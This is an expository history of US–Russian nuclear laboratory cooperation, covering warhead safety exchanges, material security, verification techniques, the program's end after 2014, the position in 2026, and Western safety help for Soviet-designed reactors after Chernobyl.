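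In Snezhinsk on 29 February, the directors drafted a list of subjects for joint work, including the safety of weapons during dismantlement, the prevention of unauthorized use and joint responses to emergencies. Hecker later heard that White House staff had declared that the document did not exist and thrown it in the wastebasket. Watkins let the laboratories work together only on fundamental science. Officials at the Energy and State departments wrote ground rules in April, and in May representatives of the laboratories met in Moscow to choose topics and name a liaison officer at each institute.

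### Why physics came first

One of the first subjects was explosive pulsed power. The experimenters set up a magnetic field inside a metal tube and crush the tube inward with high explosive. Because the metal conducts electricity, most of the field cannot escape in time and gets squeezed into a smaller space. If none of it leaked out, the field strength would rise from *B*₁ to

*B*₂ = *B*₁ × (*r*₁ / *r*₂)²

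as the radius of the tube shrank from *r*₁ to *r*₂. A tube crushed to a tenth of its radius would therefore make the field 100 times stronger. Physicists use such fields, and the large electric currents that go with them, to study matter under extreme conditions.

Weapon designers already knew how to drive metal inward evenly with explosives, which made them good at experiments whose results they could publish without describing a warhead. By Roth's account, Los Alamos and Sarov alone produced more than 400 joint papers and conference presentations. Each side could judge the other's competence from the work, and the Russians, who lacked modern computers but had inventive experimental equipment, could take part as equals.

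The experiments also reassured the officials who decided what scientists could say. In *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement*, edited by Hecker (2023), Rodion Voznyuk, a weapons analyst at Snezhinsk, said that the early workshops let Russian security officers see scientists talk to Americans without breaking the rules. Olga Vorontsova of Sarov summed up the first contacts as high-energy-density physics and fences, and said they had shown the Russians that they were not leaking secrets and that neither side was far ahead in its designs. This confidence probably mattered more than friendship between scientists, because permits had to come from officials in Moscow.

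The joint work in basic science had some military value. Lev Ryabev, a senior official in the Russian atomic energy ministry, thought it had produced nothing directly usable in a warhead but had helped the Russians who looked after the stockpile understand the physics better. Washington came to regard this as a benefit, because both governments wanted a complete ban on nuclear tests and would then have to rely on their designers' judgment. When the American official Jerry Freedman asked Ryabev in December 1995 what worried him most about maintaining Russian weapons under a ban, he answered, "People." In March 1996 President Clinton made it American policy to sustain the scientific competence of the people responsible for both stockpiles. A protocol that June limited the joint science to unclassified topics and required participants to avoid direct applications to warheads, according to the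 *Historical Overview of Lab-to-Lab Interactions* (2023).

### Guarding plutonium and uranium

Material protection, control and accounting means guarding plutonium and highly enriched uranium, limiting and watching the people who handle them, and measuring the quantities held. Soviet sites had depended heavily on closed cities and obedient staff. According to CISAC's *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe*, a Russian specialist at a planning meeting in July 1993 asked Paul White of Los Alamos what one does "when you can no longer count on people" to obey the rules. Vorontsova said that in Soviet times a terrorist on the staff had been unthinkable. Upgraded sites therefore needed protection against employees with valid passes as well as intruders.

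Measurement alone cannot show that no plutonium is missing. A plant that holds ten tons of plutonium and measures it to within 0.1 percent could lose 10 kilograms without its staff noticing. For comparison, Arms Control Wonk's *Doomed to Cooperate with the Nuclear Competition* (2018) gives the amount in the Nagasaki bomb as six kilograms. Staff can keep much better track of the plutonium if they store it in sealed containers, count the containers, and remeasure only those with a broken seal. They also need locks and detectors at the exits, because an inventory reveals a theft only after it has happened.

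The US Defense Department signed an agreement on such work with the Russian atomic energy ministry in 1993, but made very little progress. The American laboratories then persuaded the Energy Department to let them deal directly with Russian institutes. Charles Curtis, an under secretary in the department, found the first funding in April 1994. In June, Hecker signed contracts with Sarov, Snezhinsk and the Kurchatov Institute, a research center in Moscow.

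Two projects from that summer did the most to spread the work, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Materials*. At the Kurchatov Institute, the partners upgraded a single structure, Building 116. At Sarov, Russian engineers built a model system and showed it to people from other nuclear sites in the spring of 1995. Mikhailov, by then the atomic energy minister, was so impressed that in May he had the demonstration moved to his Moscow headquarters, where plant managers, officials and journalists saw it. Managers who distrusted foreigners could watch Russian colleagues operate the system before letting Americans into their own plants.

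Access became harder as the work moved from research institutes to military sites. The navy at first admitted only a few Americans, and Russian officials insisted on secrecy. Byron Gardner, who led the American upgrade program, said in Hecker's book, Roth's main source, that his team could not discuss the work with anyone outside it, even in Washington or at the laboratories. The 12th GUMO, the military directorate in charge of Russia's warheads, at first would not share information about its storage sites. The Stimson Center reports that it accepted American security equipment and installed it without American help. This protected the sites' secrets, but the Americans had no direct way to check that the equipment worked there.

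Over 20 years the Energy Department spent roughly $4 billion and helped improve security at hundreds of locations holding hundreds of tons of material. Some 10,000 people took training courses. The former Soviet states had about 1,500 tons of plutonium and highly enriched uranium when the Soviet Union broke up, so the upgrades could have covered anywhere from about a seventh of the total to well over half. Roth also cites Russian specialists who thought that accounting and everyday attention to security still needed work when cooperation ended, and Russian staff would have to maintain the upgrades from then on.

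### From containers to a warhead agreement

The laboratories came to discuss warheads through work on a container. In 1992 Sandia was designing one to carry and store Russian pits, the plutonium cores of warheads, and its engineers needed to know something about the pits' size and heat. Freedman, then at Sandia, called these delicate issues. Exact figures would have been revealing, because a pit's heat rises with the amount of plutonium in it. But a container designer can work with upper limits, which hide the true figures if they are set high enough. Rady Ilkaev of Sarov, who led the Russian side, kept the talks to what the container required.

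During a visit to Los Alamos that December, Ilkaev and his colleagues asked for a separate conversation about dismantling warheads. Russia was bringing home unprecedented numbers of weapons, some of them past their certified life. Dismantling can be the most dangerous stage of a weapon's life because its parts corrode and change shape over the years, and the high explosive may become easier to set off. Ilkaev proposed direct, unclassified consultations. White reported this to Washington and heard nothing for months.

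Sandia vice president Roger Hagengruber set aside $1 million from the weapons program without waiting for an answer. With the State Department's permission, the three American laboratories started joint seminars. In July 1993 six Americans met about 30 Russians in Ekaterinburg, where a Russian greeted them by shouting "Colleagues!" and the two groups agreed to draw up a glossary. By the end of September they had 40 projects worth $500,000, an average of $12,500 each, and such sums mattered to Russian institutes at the time.

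Four symposia followed between October 1993 and March 1994, on subjects such as risk analysis and hazardous materials. Meanwhile, the Russians had given the Americans a draft of a formal agreement. The negotiators needed only three short rounds of talks, and ministers signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange in December 1994. It took effect in June 1995 for five years and was renewed for five more. Its three working groups each had an American and a Russian chairman.

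| Subject | American lead | Russian lead |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security during dismantlement | Los Alamos | Sarov |
| Protecting weapons from the outside, in storage and transport | Sandia | VNIIA, a Moscow institute similar to Sandia |
| Handling sensitive information; emergency response | Livermore | Snezhinsk |

German Smirnov of VNIIA, who chaired the storage and transport group with a Sandia colleague, said that the group moved fastest because its subject was the least sensitive. The dismantlement group held only one workshop on the subject that had prompted Ilkaev's request. It took place in Sarov in June 2000, seven and a half years after the request.

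At the workshop, Livermore specialists described how they removed high explosive that had bonded to metal parts. They dissolved it with dimethyl sulfoxide, a common industrial solvent, instead of prying or cutting it off. A Russian stood up and said the Americans had just given them a gift. The advice could prevent an explosion in a dismantlement plant, yet it disclosed little about the shape or workings of an American warhead. It was also easy to pass on in a talk, since the Russians could buy the solvent and try it on their own parts.

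### How to discuss a secret without telling it

A specialist who explains exactly what he wants to hide reveals part of it. Evgeny Avrorin of Snezhinsk had faced this problem before the 1988 tests, when his side struggled to explain its worry about the American measuring cable without disclosing sensitive information.

In the later work, the laboratories could drop a project that worried either government without recording which side had objected. Under another rule that Vorontsova described, the specialists sorted information into what they could never exchange, what they could share only with each other, and what they could tell anyone. The warhead exchange dealt mostly with the second kind. Before Arkady Brish, a veteran designer at VNIIA, lectured at Sandia, Mikhailov told him to explain broad approaches and leave out the details.

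Much of the exchange concerned hazards and working practices around weapons. A wildfire burned 30 percent of Los Alamos's land in May 2000, and Sarov fought a peat fire at the edge of its nuclear complex in 2010, so the two laboratories, and even the two cities' fire departments, had much to compare. They also had much to compare on lightning protection, human error and the handling of damaged weapons. CISAC cites a Russian safety expert who said that the exchanges led his country to adopt new federal regulations on weapon safety and emergency response.

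### Seals and the TOBOS system

A tamper-indicating device shows that someone has opened a container but does not keep anyone out. A simple seal, such as a numbered wire loop, reveals tampering only when an inspector checks it. Sarov and Sandia engineers worked on an active seal that reports by radio, which Blagin, Samigulin and colleagues (2007) describe as a way to promptly detect any kind of access to a container. The *SNL/VNIIEF Storage Monitoring Collaboration* lists related devices, including a "Smart Bolt" that served as both tag and seal, and field trials in which the partners monitored stored material remotely. Remote monitoring meant that fewer people had to enter the store, which reduced their radiation dose and the opportunities for theft.

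VNIIA and other Russian organizations developed an automated monitoring and inventory system, AMIS, which tracks the condition of a warhead inside its container. Sandia had its own sensor platform, the T-1. The two institutes exchanged devices and tested them, so each learned how the other monitored a container without learning what was in it. Andrey Sviridov of VNIIA told Hecker that both devices worked in the tests and did much the same job.

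The next step was to give the method to the soldiers who would use it. This project was called TOBOS, from the Russian for "technologies for ensuring the safety of dangerous systems". The 12th GUMO offered a defense ministry research center in the north of St. Petersburg, where specialists tested versions for storage sites, road vehicles and trains. Sviridov believed TOBOS was the only project under the agreement in which the weapons laboratories and military agencies of both countries took an active part. After it ended, the Russian defense ministry installed some of the technology at its own facilities. This is better evidence that the technology was useful than a successful trial, because by then the ministry was making its own choices.

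### The information barrier

A seal can show that a container has stayed shut, but not that it held a warhead or plutonium when it was sealed. To check the contents, an inspector has to measure the radiation they emit, and a full measurement could reveal design secrets. An information barrier lets the instrument take the measurement but shows the inspector only whether the object passed.

For plutonium, a check might go like this:

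1. The owner places a closed container in the instrument, whose detectors and computer sit inside a sealed housing.
2. One detector records gamma rays, from which the computer works out the share of plutonium-240. The share is low in weapon plutonium.
3. Another counts neutrons that arrive together, which come mostly from plutonium-240 nuclei splitting on their own, and the computer estimates how much plutonium-240 there is.
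4. The computer divides that amount by the share to get the total mass. For example, 0.24 kilograms of plutonium-240 at a share of 6 percent means 4 kilograms of plutonium.
5. It compares the share and the mass with limits that both sides have agreed, turns on a green or a red light, and erases the data.

Los Alamos and Sarov built equipment of this kind for plutonium in sealed containers. *Multi-aspect System for Measurement of Attributes of Fissile Materials and Explosives* (Kostenko, Rubanenko and colleagues, 2007) describes a system that Snezhinsk and Sandia developed under the warhead exchange, which also covered uranium and high explosives. A simpler approach is to check only that the contents have not changed. According to Sandia Lab News' *Warhead monitor captures radiation signals*, Sandia engineers designed a monitor to sit on top of a warhead container, take a radiation signature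 and report whether the contents were still there and undisturbed, without storing classified data.

The barrier has the same weakness as negative guidance, because each yes-or-no answer reveals some information. An inspector who could choose a new limit each time could narrow a range of 8 kilograms to 8 grams with ten answers. The two sides therefore have to fix the limits before any measurement and set them far enough from the true values that a pass reveals little.

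The owner and the inspector also have to trust the machine. The owner worries that it secretly stores the data, and the inspector worries that the owner has wired the green light to come on every time. Neither can take the machine apart after it has measured a secret object. Instead, they can build several identical units, let the inspector pick some at random to take home and dismantle, and use the rest for measurements. If the owner had rigged them all, an inspector who knew what to look for would be certain to find out.

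White said that the governments never used the dismantlement monitoring techniques in practice. The engineers had shown that an inspector could confirm a warhead's presence without seeing its design, but no agreement required such inspections.

### How much the cooperation achieved

In the *Epilogue* to *Doomed to Cooperate*, Hecker writes that none of the West's fears about the Russian nuclear complex came true. Nobody stole or sold a nuclear weapon, there was no serious nuclear accident, and the losses of material and expertise were small. In his overview, which Arms Control Wonk quotes, he attributes this outcome to the professionalism and patriotism of Russian nuclear workers and to timely American help.

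The absence of a disaster is weak evidence that the cooperation worked, because such disasters are unlikely in any given year. Suppose the yearly chance of someone stealing a weapon was 5 percent without help and 1 percent with it. The chance of no theft over ten years would then be about 60 percent (0.95¹⁰) without help and about 90 percent (0.99¹⁰) with it. A decade without a theft would therefore be only one and a half times as likely with cooperation, even though cooperation cut the yearly risk by four-fifths.

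The timing also suggests that the Russian workers deserve credit. The laboratories signed their first contracts for protecting material in June 1994, two and a half years after the Soviet Union dissolved, and reached the naval sites later still. Russian staff protected the weapons during the worst of the confusion mostly with their own methods. But material may disappear unnoticed from a site without a measured inventory, so the record for those first years may look better than it should.

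Changes in Russian practice are stronger evidence. Mikhailov promoted the Sarov demonstration to his own managers, the defense ministry installed monitoring technology after TOBOS, and Russian regulators rewrote their rules. Russia would probably have made some of these improvements once it had money, but in the mid-1990s it had very little. The cooperation most likely brought them forward by several years, to a time when theft was easiest and the staff were poorest.

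### Broken promises and the end of the warhead exchange

Irvin Lindemuth, a Los Alamos physicist who had worked with Sarov on pulsed power, argued early in the Obama administration that the United States had squandered much of this goodwill. The leaders of the Russian weapons institutes valued joint science above the other programs, and they had a say in the security projects that Washington cared about most. He thought American officials may have made them reluctant to help in other areas by turning down their scientific proposals and failing to keep promises of more collaboration. He feared that Russia might even resume nuclear testing.

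Other participants' accounts support his complaint about promises. After a meeting with US Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary, Mikhailov's side believed that the United States would supply fast modern computers. The State and Commerce departments forbade the sale, and the dispute caused resentment for years. Five joint workshops on computing, the last in 1997, were going well when an Energy Department official barred his program from funding any more. The decision baffled the Russians. Freedman struggled throughout to find funds for the American specialists.

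Yuri Barmakov, who directed VNIIA, told Hecker that curiosity and money had first drawn his institute in. As its finances improved, it cared more about scientific and technical problems, but by the early 2000s the work with the American laboratories was slowing. If other institutes felt the same, Washington was cutting back the scientific work that Russians still wanted just as they stopped needing the money. Lindemuth's fear about testing is much more speculative. A government deciding whether to test would think first about its warheads and its rivals, and would give little weight to a canceled workshop.

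The warhead exchange also had problems. When the governments renewed it in 2000, they added cooperation on dismantlement, in a statement that White called deliberately ambiguous. The program received a large amount of American money, and laboratories that had never designed weapons joined. Much of the new work was meant to let each side verify that the other was dismantling warheads, which has more to do with arms control than safety. Several Sandia participants thought the program had lost its focus. Voznyuk said that specialists could discuss safety in general terms, but that verification required specifics, which the Russian authorities refused to allow.

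Russian officials told the institutes in 2003 to sign no new contracts, and the agreement lapsed in 2005. The following year the United States proposed additional documents on liability and intellectual property. The two sides argued over them for so long that the laboratories never regained a legal basis for new work, and by 2009 Sandia had closed its last projects under the exchange.

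## The end of American–Russian nuclear security cooperation

After the warhead exchange lapsed, the United States kept paying for fences, detectors and guard training across Russia. In 2005 Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin had agreed in Bratislava to speed up this work and finish it by 2008, and Russia let it continue past the deadline. Most of it stopped at the end of 2014, nine months after Russia annexed Crimea. Russia had already refused to renew the main agreement in October 2012, so the annexation may not fully explain why the work ended.

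### Russia declines to renew the umbrella agreement

The 1992 umbrella agreement, which protected Americans from almost all liability for accidents, was due to expire in June 2013. A dispute over liability had nearly ended it in 2006. Even so, Senator Lugar, who visited Russia in August 2012, said the extension American officials drafted that year was virtually identical to the existing text. He expected the Russians to object, Collina reported in *Nunn-Lugar Program’s Future Uncertain*.

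On 10 October 2012 Sergey Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said the Americans knew that Russia did not want another extension. Russian officials had told their American counterparts that they no longer needed the money and had state secrets to guard, according to RIA Novosti's *Russia Walks Out of Nunn-Lugar Agreement*. But the Foreign Ministry also asked for "a more modern legal framework", and Lugar thought, based on his talks in August, that Russia wanted to amend the program rather than end it.

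Russia ended part of the cooperation and changed the terms of the rest. On 14 June 2013, three days before the old agreement expired, the two governments agreed on a replacement. They attached it to a 2003 agreement under which several countries were helping Russia with spent reactor fuel and radioactive waste.

| Subject | Umbrella agreement | Arrangement of June 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Russian Defense Ministry | Took part | Left out |
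| Destruction of missiles and chemical weapons | American help | Russia to finish at its own expense |
| Security of warheads in storage and transport | American help | No further American help |
| Security of plutonium and enriched uranium | American help | American help at civilian sites and in the weapons complex |
| Accident claims against Americans | Almost all barred | Russia could go to court after 90 days of talks |

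Rosatom, the state corporation that had taken over the atomic energy ministry's plants and weapons institutes, stayed in the program. The new terms gave an explicit legal basis to some work that had lacked one, such as moving nuclear material to fewer sites. But officials then spent many months renegotiating access and rewriting contracts.

Americans disagreed about how much this mattered. *Nunn-Lugar Program Scaled Back* quotes a Republican congressional staffer as saying that the programs now ending were largely complete, "at least as much as the Russians are going to allow us to do". Paul Walker, a former congressional staffer, welcomed the new agreement but pointed out that thousands of warheads and hundreds of launch systems had yet to be dismantled. He supposed Russia had decided that the money was not worth letting foreigners into its most sensitive military sites.

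### The research agreement of September 2013

Three months later, in Vienna on 16 September 2013, US Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz and Rosatom's director, Sergey Kirienko, signed a different kind of agreement, covering joint research on reactor safety, fast reactors, fusion, nuclear security and asteroid defense. The two countries were to be equal partners and each would bear its own costs, according to Nuclear Engineering International. An annex dealt with intellectual property, one of the two issues that had left the weapons laboratories without a legal basis for new work since 2006.

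Moniz and Kirienko met again in December and, according to Kirienko's account reported by TASS, drew up a list of projects that included an international fast research reactor. So three months before the annexation, Russia was leaving programs in which it received help but was still planning new ones as an equal.

### The break in 2014

The United States responded to the annexation by cutting off nearly all cooperation with Russia, except work on nuclear security, arms control and nonproliferation that served American interests. In March it suspended cooperation on nuclear energy and the two governments' working group on nuclear energy and security. Sputnik (2015) reported that Rosatom later complained it had learned of the working group's suspension from the State Department's website. In May the Energy Department barred Russian scientists from doing research in its laboratories and American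 scientists from visiting Russian ones, though its officials could still travel to Russia for security projects.

In effect, Washington was withdrawing the cooperation Moscow wanted while asking to keep what it wanted itself. Several specialists at the Stanley Foundation's conference that October doubted that this could last. The same month, Russia announced that it would no longer take part in the American-led summits on nuclear security.

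On 16 December 2014, officials meeting in Moscow signed a three-page document recording that Russia would accept no more American help in protecting its largest stocks of weapon material. The Boston Globe first reported this in January, in an article excerpted in the Carnegie Endowment's *Russia Ends U.S. Nuclear Security Alliance* (2015). Also in December, the US Congress withheld the $92.3 million that the Energy Department had requested for security work in Russia in fiscal year 2015. That vote did not cause the break. Roth points out in *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation* (2015) that money left over from earlier years would have paid for a substantial program if Russia had allowed one.

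Rosatom replied to the Globe's report by insisting that cooperation would continue. It also said it was ready to resume the joint work "strictly on the basis of equality, mutual benefit, and respect" once the Americans were ready too, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Most U.S.-Russian Nuclear Work Ends* (2015).

### Causes older than Crimea

Most of the reasons that Russians and Americans gave for the break were in place well before 2014.

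| Cause | Early sign | What it best explains |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion of site visits | Early 1990s, when Russia opposed American access to most facilities | Removal of the Defense Ministry from the program in 2013 |
| Resentment at being a recipient | Present throughout, according to Western experts | Refusal to renew the old agreement |
| Unequal liability terms | 2006, when renewal nearly failed | Refusal to renew the old agreement |
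| Recovered finances | 2012 at the latest, when Moscow said it did not need the money | Russia's ability to refuse |
| American suspensions | March 2014 | Loss of joint science and energy work |
| Conflict over Ukraine | February–March 2014 | Speed and breadth of the final break |

Energy Department officials insisted on checking the work they paid for, which in time gained them access to nearly all of Russia's permanent warhead storage sites and to most of the buildings that held weapons-usable material. The Federal Security Service, Russia's domestic intelligence agency, suspected them of using the visits to gather intelligence, and even visitors with no such aim learned how a site was protected. Some specialists at the Stanley Foundation's conference thought Russia might have tolerated visits better if its own experts had received similar access to American sites.

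Russian officials also resented that they often had no equal part in planning the security of their own facilities. They objected to looking like "a charity case", as Digges (2013) put it. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, told PRI (2015) that during the Ukraine crisis it was no longer politically sustainable in Russia to call the country weak and in need of American help.

Suspicion and resentment were about as old as the program, so they cannot explain the timing by themselves. By 2012, however, Russia could afford to act on them, and politics had changed. Putin had personally agreed to the Bratislava plan, but when he returned to the presidency that year he was convinced, according to Roth, that Washington was working to undermine him.

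Without the annexation, American-funded upgrades would probably still have ended within a few years. Most contracts for them included no work after 2014, although the two sides had expected many of the activities with Rosatom to run through 2018. Joint science would probably have survived, because Russia had just agreed to share its cost. Instead, the conflict over Ukraine and the American response to it ended nearly all cooperation.

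### What stopped and what continued

At the start of 2015, joint work stopped at 18 civilian facilities that stored weapon material and at some of Russia's closed nuclear cities, according to Bellona, an environmental group that follows Russian nuclear affairs. The United States also stopped paying for radiation detectors at Russian ports, airports and border crossings. Upgrades at eight Rosatom sites remained unfinished.

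The two countries had already installed almost all the major equipment they had planned, so the end of cooperation harmed upkeep and knowledge more than the supply of equipment. American specialists no longer visited most of the important sites, so they could not see whether a detector still worked or whether guards switched it off when it became a nuisance. Russian managers lost regular contact with people who dealt with the same problems.

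American officials expected several activities to go on:

- returning Russian-made highly enriched uranium from research reactors in other countries, with Kazakhstan and Poland next
- cooperation with the Russian nuclear regulator
- security work at some Russian sites outside Rosatom
- exchanges on transport security and on staff attitudes to security

The two countries also still co-chaired the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, a group of more than 80 states. Much of the surviving cooperation took place outside Russia or in meeting rooms, where the Federal Security Service had fewer secrets to protect and neither side was receiving aid. The American list may have been optimistic, since Russia had said at the December meeting that it planned to phase out joint projects in all areas during 2015, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia suspends cooperation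 agreement with the United States* (2016).

### Whether Russian security got worse

Roth predicted in 2015 that some of the upgrades would decay, but he did not measure a decline. When the visits ended, the United States also lost its most direct way to measure one.

He had good reason to worry. The United States had been budgeting about $100 million a year for security and nonproliferation work in Russia. The Russian government had not increased its own spending at sites where the United States had already withdrawn money. In 2006, staff from several facilities had told American officials that they might not be able to maintain the upgrades alone. Some American equipment had already fallen into disrepair.

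The disagreement over theft by employees was harder to solve with money. Russian rules did not require plants to run the analyses that would reveal repeated small thefts. A worker who took 50 grams of plutonium a week would have six kilograms after 120 weeks, enough for a Nagasaki-type bomb. Some Russian specialists doubted that insiders would steal. Yet Rosatom reportedly dismissed 68 executives and 208 middle managers over corruption between 2009 and 2012. Those dismissals make it harder to assume that people with valid passes will obey the rules, although taking a bribe is very different from stealing plutonium.

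An Energy Department spokesman said in February 2015 that Russia would fund the work the Americans had been planning. Russia could afford it, and had installed detectors at exits and tightened its regulations during the years of cooperation. Russian experts argued that the joint program had met all its objectives and left nothing more to do. That claim is too strong, because nuclear security depends on daily habits, but security did not necessarily collapse when the Americans left.

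### The suspensions of October 2016

Russia withdrew from several remaining commitments within three days. On 3 October 2016, Putin suspended an agreement from 2000 that required each country to dispose of 34 tons of surplus weapon plutonium, enough for more than 5,600 bombs at six kilograms each.

Putin cited "unfriendly actions" by the United States and its inability to keep its side of the bargain. The second complaint had some substance. The Obama administration wanted to scrap the unfinished plant in South Carolina that was to turn the American plutonium into reactor fuel, as Physics Today's *Russia abandons plutonium destruction pact with US* (2016) explains. But Russia then wrote into law conditions for resuming the agreement that went far beyond plutonium, and that no American administration was likely to accept in return for a disposal program. The United States would have to reduce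 its forces in countries that had joined NATO since September 2000, lift its sanctions, and pay compensation for the damage they had done, Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor reported.

On 5 October the Russian government published two more decisions. It suspended the 2013 research agreement as a countermeasure to American sanctions, and it terminated a 2010 agreement on converting research reactors to uranium unsuitable for bombs. It called the conversion work largely complete, though Russia had converted only one of the six pilot reactors, Argus in Moscow, in 2014. The government said it had suspended the research agreement rather than terminating it so that cooperation could resume if relations improved. The legal arrangement of June 2013 was still in force, but little work was being done under it.

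### Arguments over renewing contact

People who had worked on the joint programs soon began to argue for new ones. In *Rebuilding U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation* (2015), Bunn proposed that specialists visit each other's facilities and give confidential advice. He added that friendships between scientists had often provided a back channel when the governments were deadlocked. Hecker argued in 2016 that nuclear safety and security require constant effort, and that the agreements needed for joint work already existed. Roth reports Hecker's view that Russian experts dreaded a return to the isolation they blamed for the 1986 Chernobyl disaster and the security crisis after the Soviet collapse.

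Unlike the old program, these proposals would not have either government pay the other to improve its sites. That addresses the Russian complaint about charity and the American complaint that Russia can pay for its own guards. Reciprocal visits would still worry the security services of both countries.

The harder objection is that resuming joint science would weaken the message Washington sent by stopping it, that Moscow could not annex territory and carry on as before. By 2016 some Americans were asking whether the United States should have helped at all, or should have left Russia alone with its deteriorating nuclear complex. Hecker answered that the danger of theft in the 1990s threatened everyone. This is persuasive for security work, since a bomb made from stolen Russian plutonium could go off in an American city, but less persuasive for a joint fast reactor. However, Russia wanted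 the scientific work in return for the security work, so Washington could not easily withhold the science as a punishment and keep the security work as a shared interest. Hecker complained that each government treated the cooperation the other preferred as a favor.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 greatly strengthened the political case against renewal. Part of the case for renewal has also weakened as the scientists involved have aged. Hecker wrote in 2016 that the skills and good will still existed, but a scientist who was 45 when the laboratory directors exchanged visits in 1992 was 79 in 2026.

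### The position in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and provided for inspections. Its expiry left the two largest nuclear arsenals without limits for the first time in more than half a century, according to AP's *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026). Limiting the number of warheads does not protect them from theft, but negotiating and verifying a treaty gives specialists from both countries a reason to meet.

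Lewis and Stein said in the podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) that the governments reportedly had an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. Russia says it offered to keep to the warhead limits for another year and received no reply. In late September a Kremlin spokesman was still complaining that talks should have begun "yesterday", DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*.

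Washington wanted China to join the talks, while Russia wanted Britain and France included if the talks grew beyond two countries. China declined in February, saying its arsenal was much smaller, according to Naharnet's *US urges new three-way nuclear deal with Russia and China* (2026).

On 19 November 2026 Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reported that Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, thought the meeting could at best start a process leading to sustained talks. The leaders' joint statement, published as Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), set no date for the dialogue and did not mention the security of weapons and materials or contact between the laboratories.

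## Western help for Soviet-designed reactors after Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine, and its fallout reached Scandinavia and the United States. From the early 1990s Western governments paid to make other Soviet-designed power reactors safer. Secrecy hindered this work far less than it hindered the warhead exchange, because the plants were civilian and improvements such as better pumps and fire doors revealed nothing about weapons. But the donors wanted the most dangerous reactors closed, and safety improvements gave the owners a reason to keep running them.

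### Why an RBMK could run away

The Chernobyl reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design that uses graphite to slow neutrons and boiling water to carry heat away. Slow neutrons split uranium more readily than fast ones. In most other power reactors, water does both jobs, so the chain reaction weakens if the water boils away. In an RBMK, the graphite keeps slowing neutrons, while steam absorbs fewer of them than liquid water does. More boiling can therefore raise the power, which causes more boiling.

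Engineers describe this effect with the void coefficient, the change in reactivity when one more percent of the coolant's volume turns to steam. (Reactivity is zero when the chain reaction is steady and positive when it is growing.) *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), puts the coefficient at about −0.00013 for an RBMK with fresh fuel and +0.00020 to +0.00025 for one in its normal refueling cycle. Losing all the water in the second case would add four to five times β, the share of neutrons that the fuel releases with a delay. Once reactivity exceeds β, the chain reaction no longer has to wait for the delayed neutrons, and power can multiply in a fraction of a second. These figures imply a β of about 0.005, so the extra steam needed to reach that point is

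0.005 / 0.00025 = 20 percent of the coolant's volume,

or 25 percent with the lower coefficient, if nothing else in the core offsets the effect.

The control rods, which absorb neutrons, made matters worse. Most had a graphite section below the absorber. When operators pulled a rod all the way out, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 meters of water above and below it. An emergency shutdown pushed the graphite down into the water below, so the power at the bottom of the core could rise before the absorber got there. The rods took 18 seconds to insert fully.

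Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna in August 1986 that the operators had caused the accident by breaking rules. The reactor's designers had not described its flaw to foreign specialists, who therefore could not fix it. The IAEA's advisers found the operator-error explanation plausible, and revised their account only after two Soviet committees had written more candid reports.

Soviet engineers made the main changes to the core themselves, before most of the Western money arrived:

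- They put more absorbing material in the core and raised the fuel's enrichment from 2.0 to 2.4 percent to make up for it. Water then does a smaller share of the absorbing, so losing it adds less power.
- They required every rod to stay at least 1.2 meters inside the core. The absorber starts closer to where it is needed, and the graphite has less water to push out.

According to *What are the key design features and shortfalls of RBMK-1000 reactor?*, RBMK reactors also needed a faster shutdown system. *Post-Chernobyl changes* (Bastien, 2000) mentions reducing the mass of graphite as another way to lower the void coefficient, though that would be a much bigger job in a finished reactor.

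### The oldest VVER-440s and the Western fixes

The other main Soviet design, the VVER, uses water both to cool the core and to slow neutrons, so it lacks the RBMK's worst flaw. But its oldest large series, the VVER-440 Model 230, had weak emergency cooling and no containment, the steel-lined concrete dome that is the last barrier to a radioactive release. If a large pipe broke, the core was more likely to overheat and radioactive material was more likely to escape. Later VVER-440s had more safety features, and the larger VVER-1000 had a containment.

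Western experts thought 25 RBMKs and Model 230s fell far below Western standards and could not be upgraded to meet them at a reasonable cost. The donors therefore paid for improvements that could be added to existing plants.

| Weakness | Fix | How it reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Operators had to diagnose a fault before responding | Emergency instructions based on symptoms | Operators can stabilize the reactor before they know the cause |
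| Operators learned emergencies from books | Full-scale copies of the control room | Crews can practice rare accidents |
| Backup systems were unreliable | Diesel generators, emergency water supplies, fast-acting valves | The core still gets cooling water when normal systems fail |
| Fire could spread through wooden doors | Metal doors, smoke detectors, fireproofing | A fire is less likely to reach safety equipment |

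Fire was a serious danger at Soviet nuclear plants, which had more than 100 fires between 1980 and 1988. In 1991, a fire at Chernobyl's second reactor destroyed a turbine hall and disabled safety systems.

### Who paid, and for what

Some of the help went directly from one plant's staff to another's, an exchange that can pass on tacit knowledge. Operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators after the accident to learn from each other, and it provided expertise to the high-risk plants in Bulgaria. An American industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, helped pass on the new emergency instructions. The official alternative was limited. Congress's auditors at GAO found that the IAEA had reviewed operations at only 13 of 61 Soviet-designed reactors, with little follow-up.

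In July 1992 the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, agreed at Munich on a plan to train operators, make quick technical repairs and strengthen national regulators. They also wanted the riskiest reactors closed as soon as practicable, but they set no dates and did not make the aid depend on closure.

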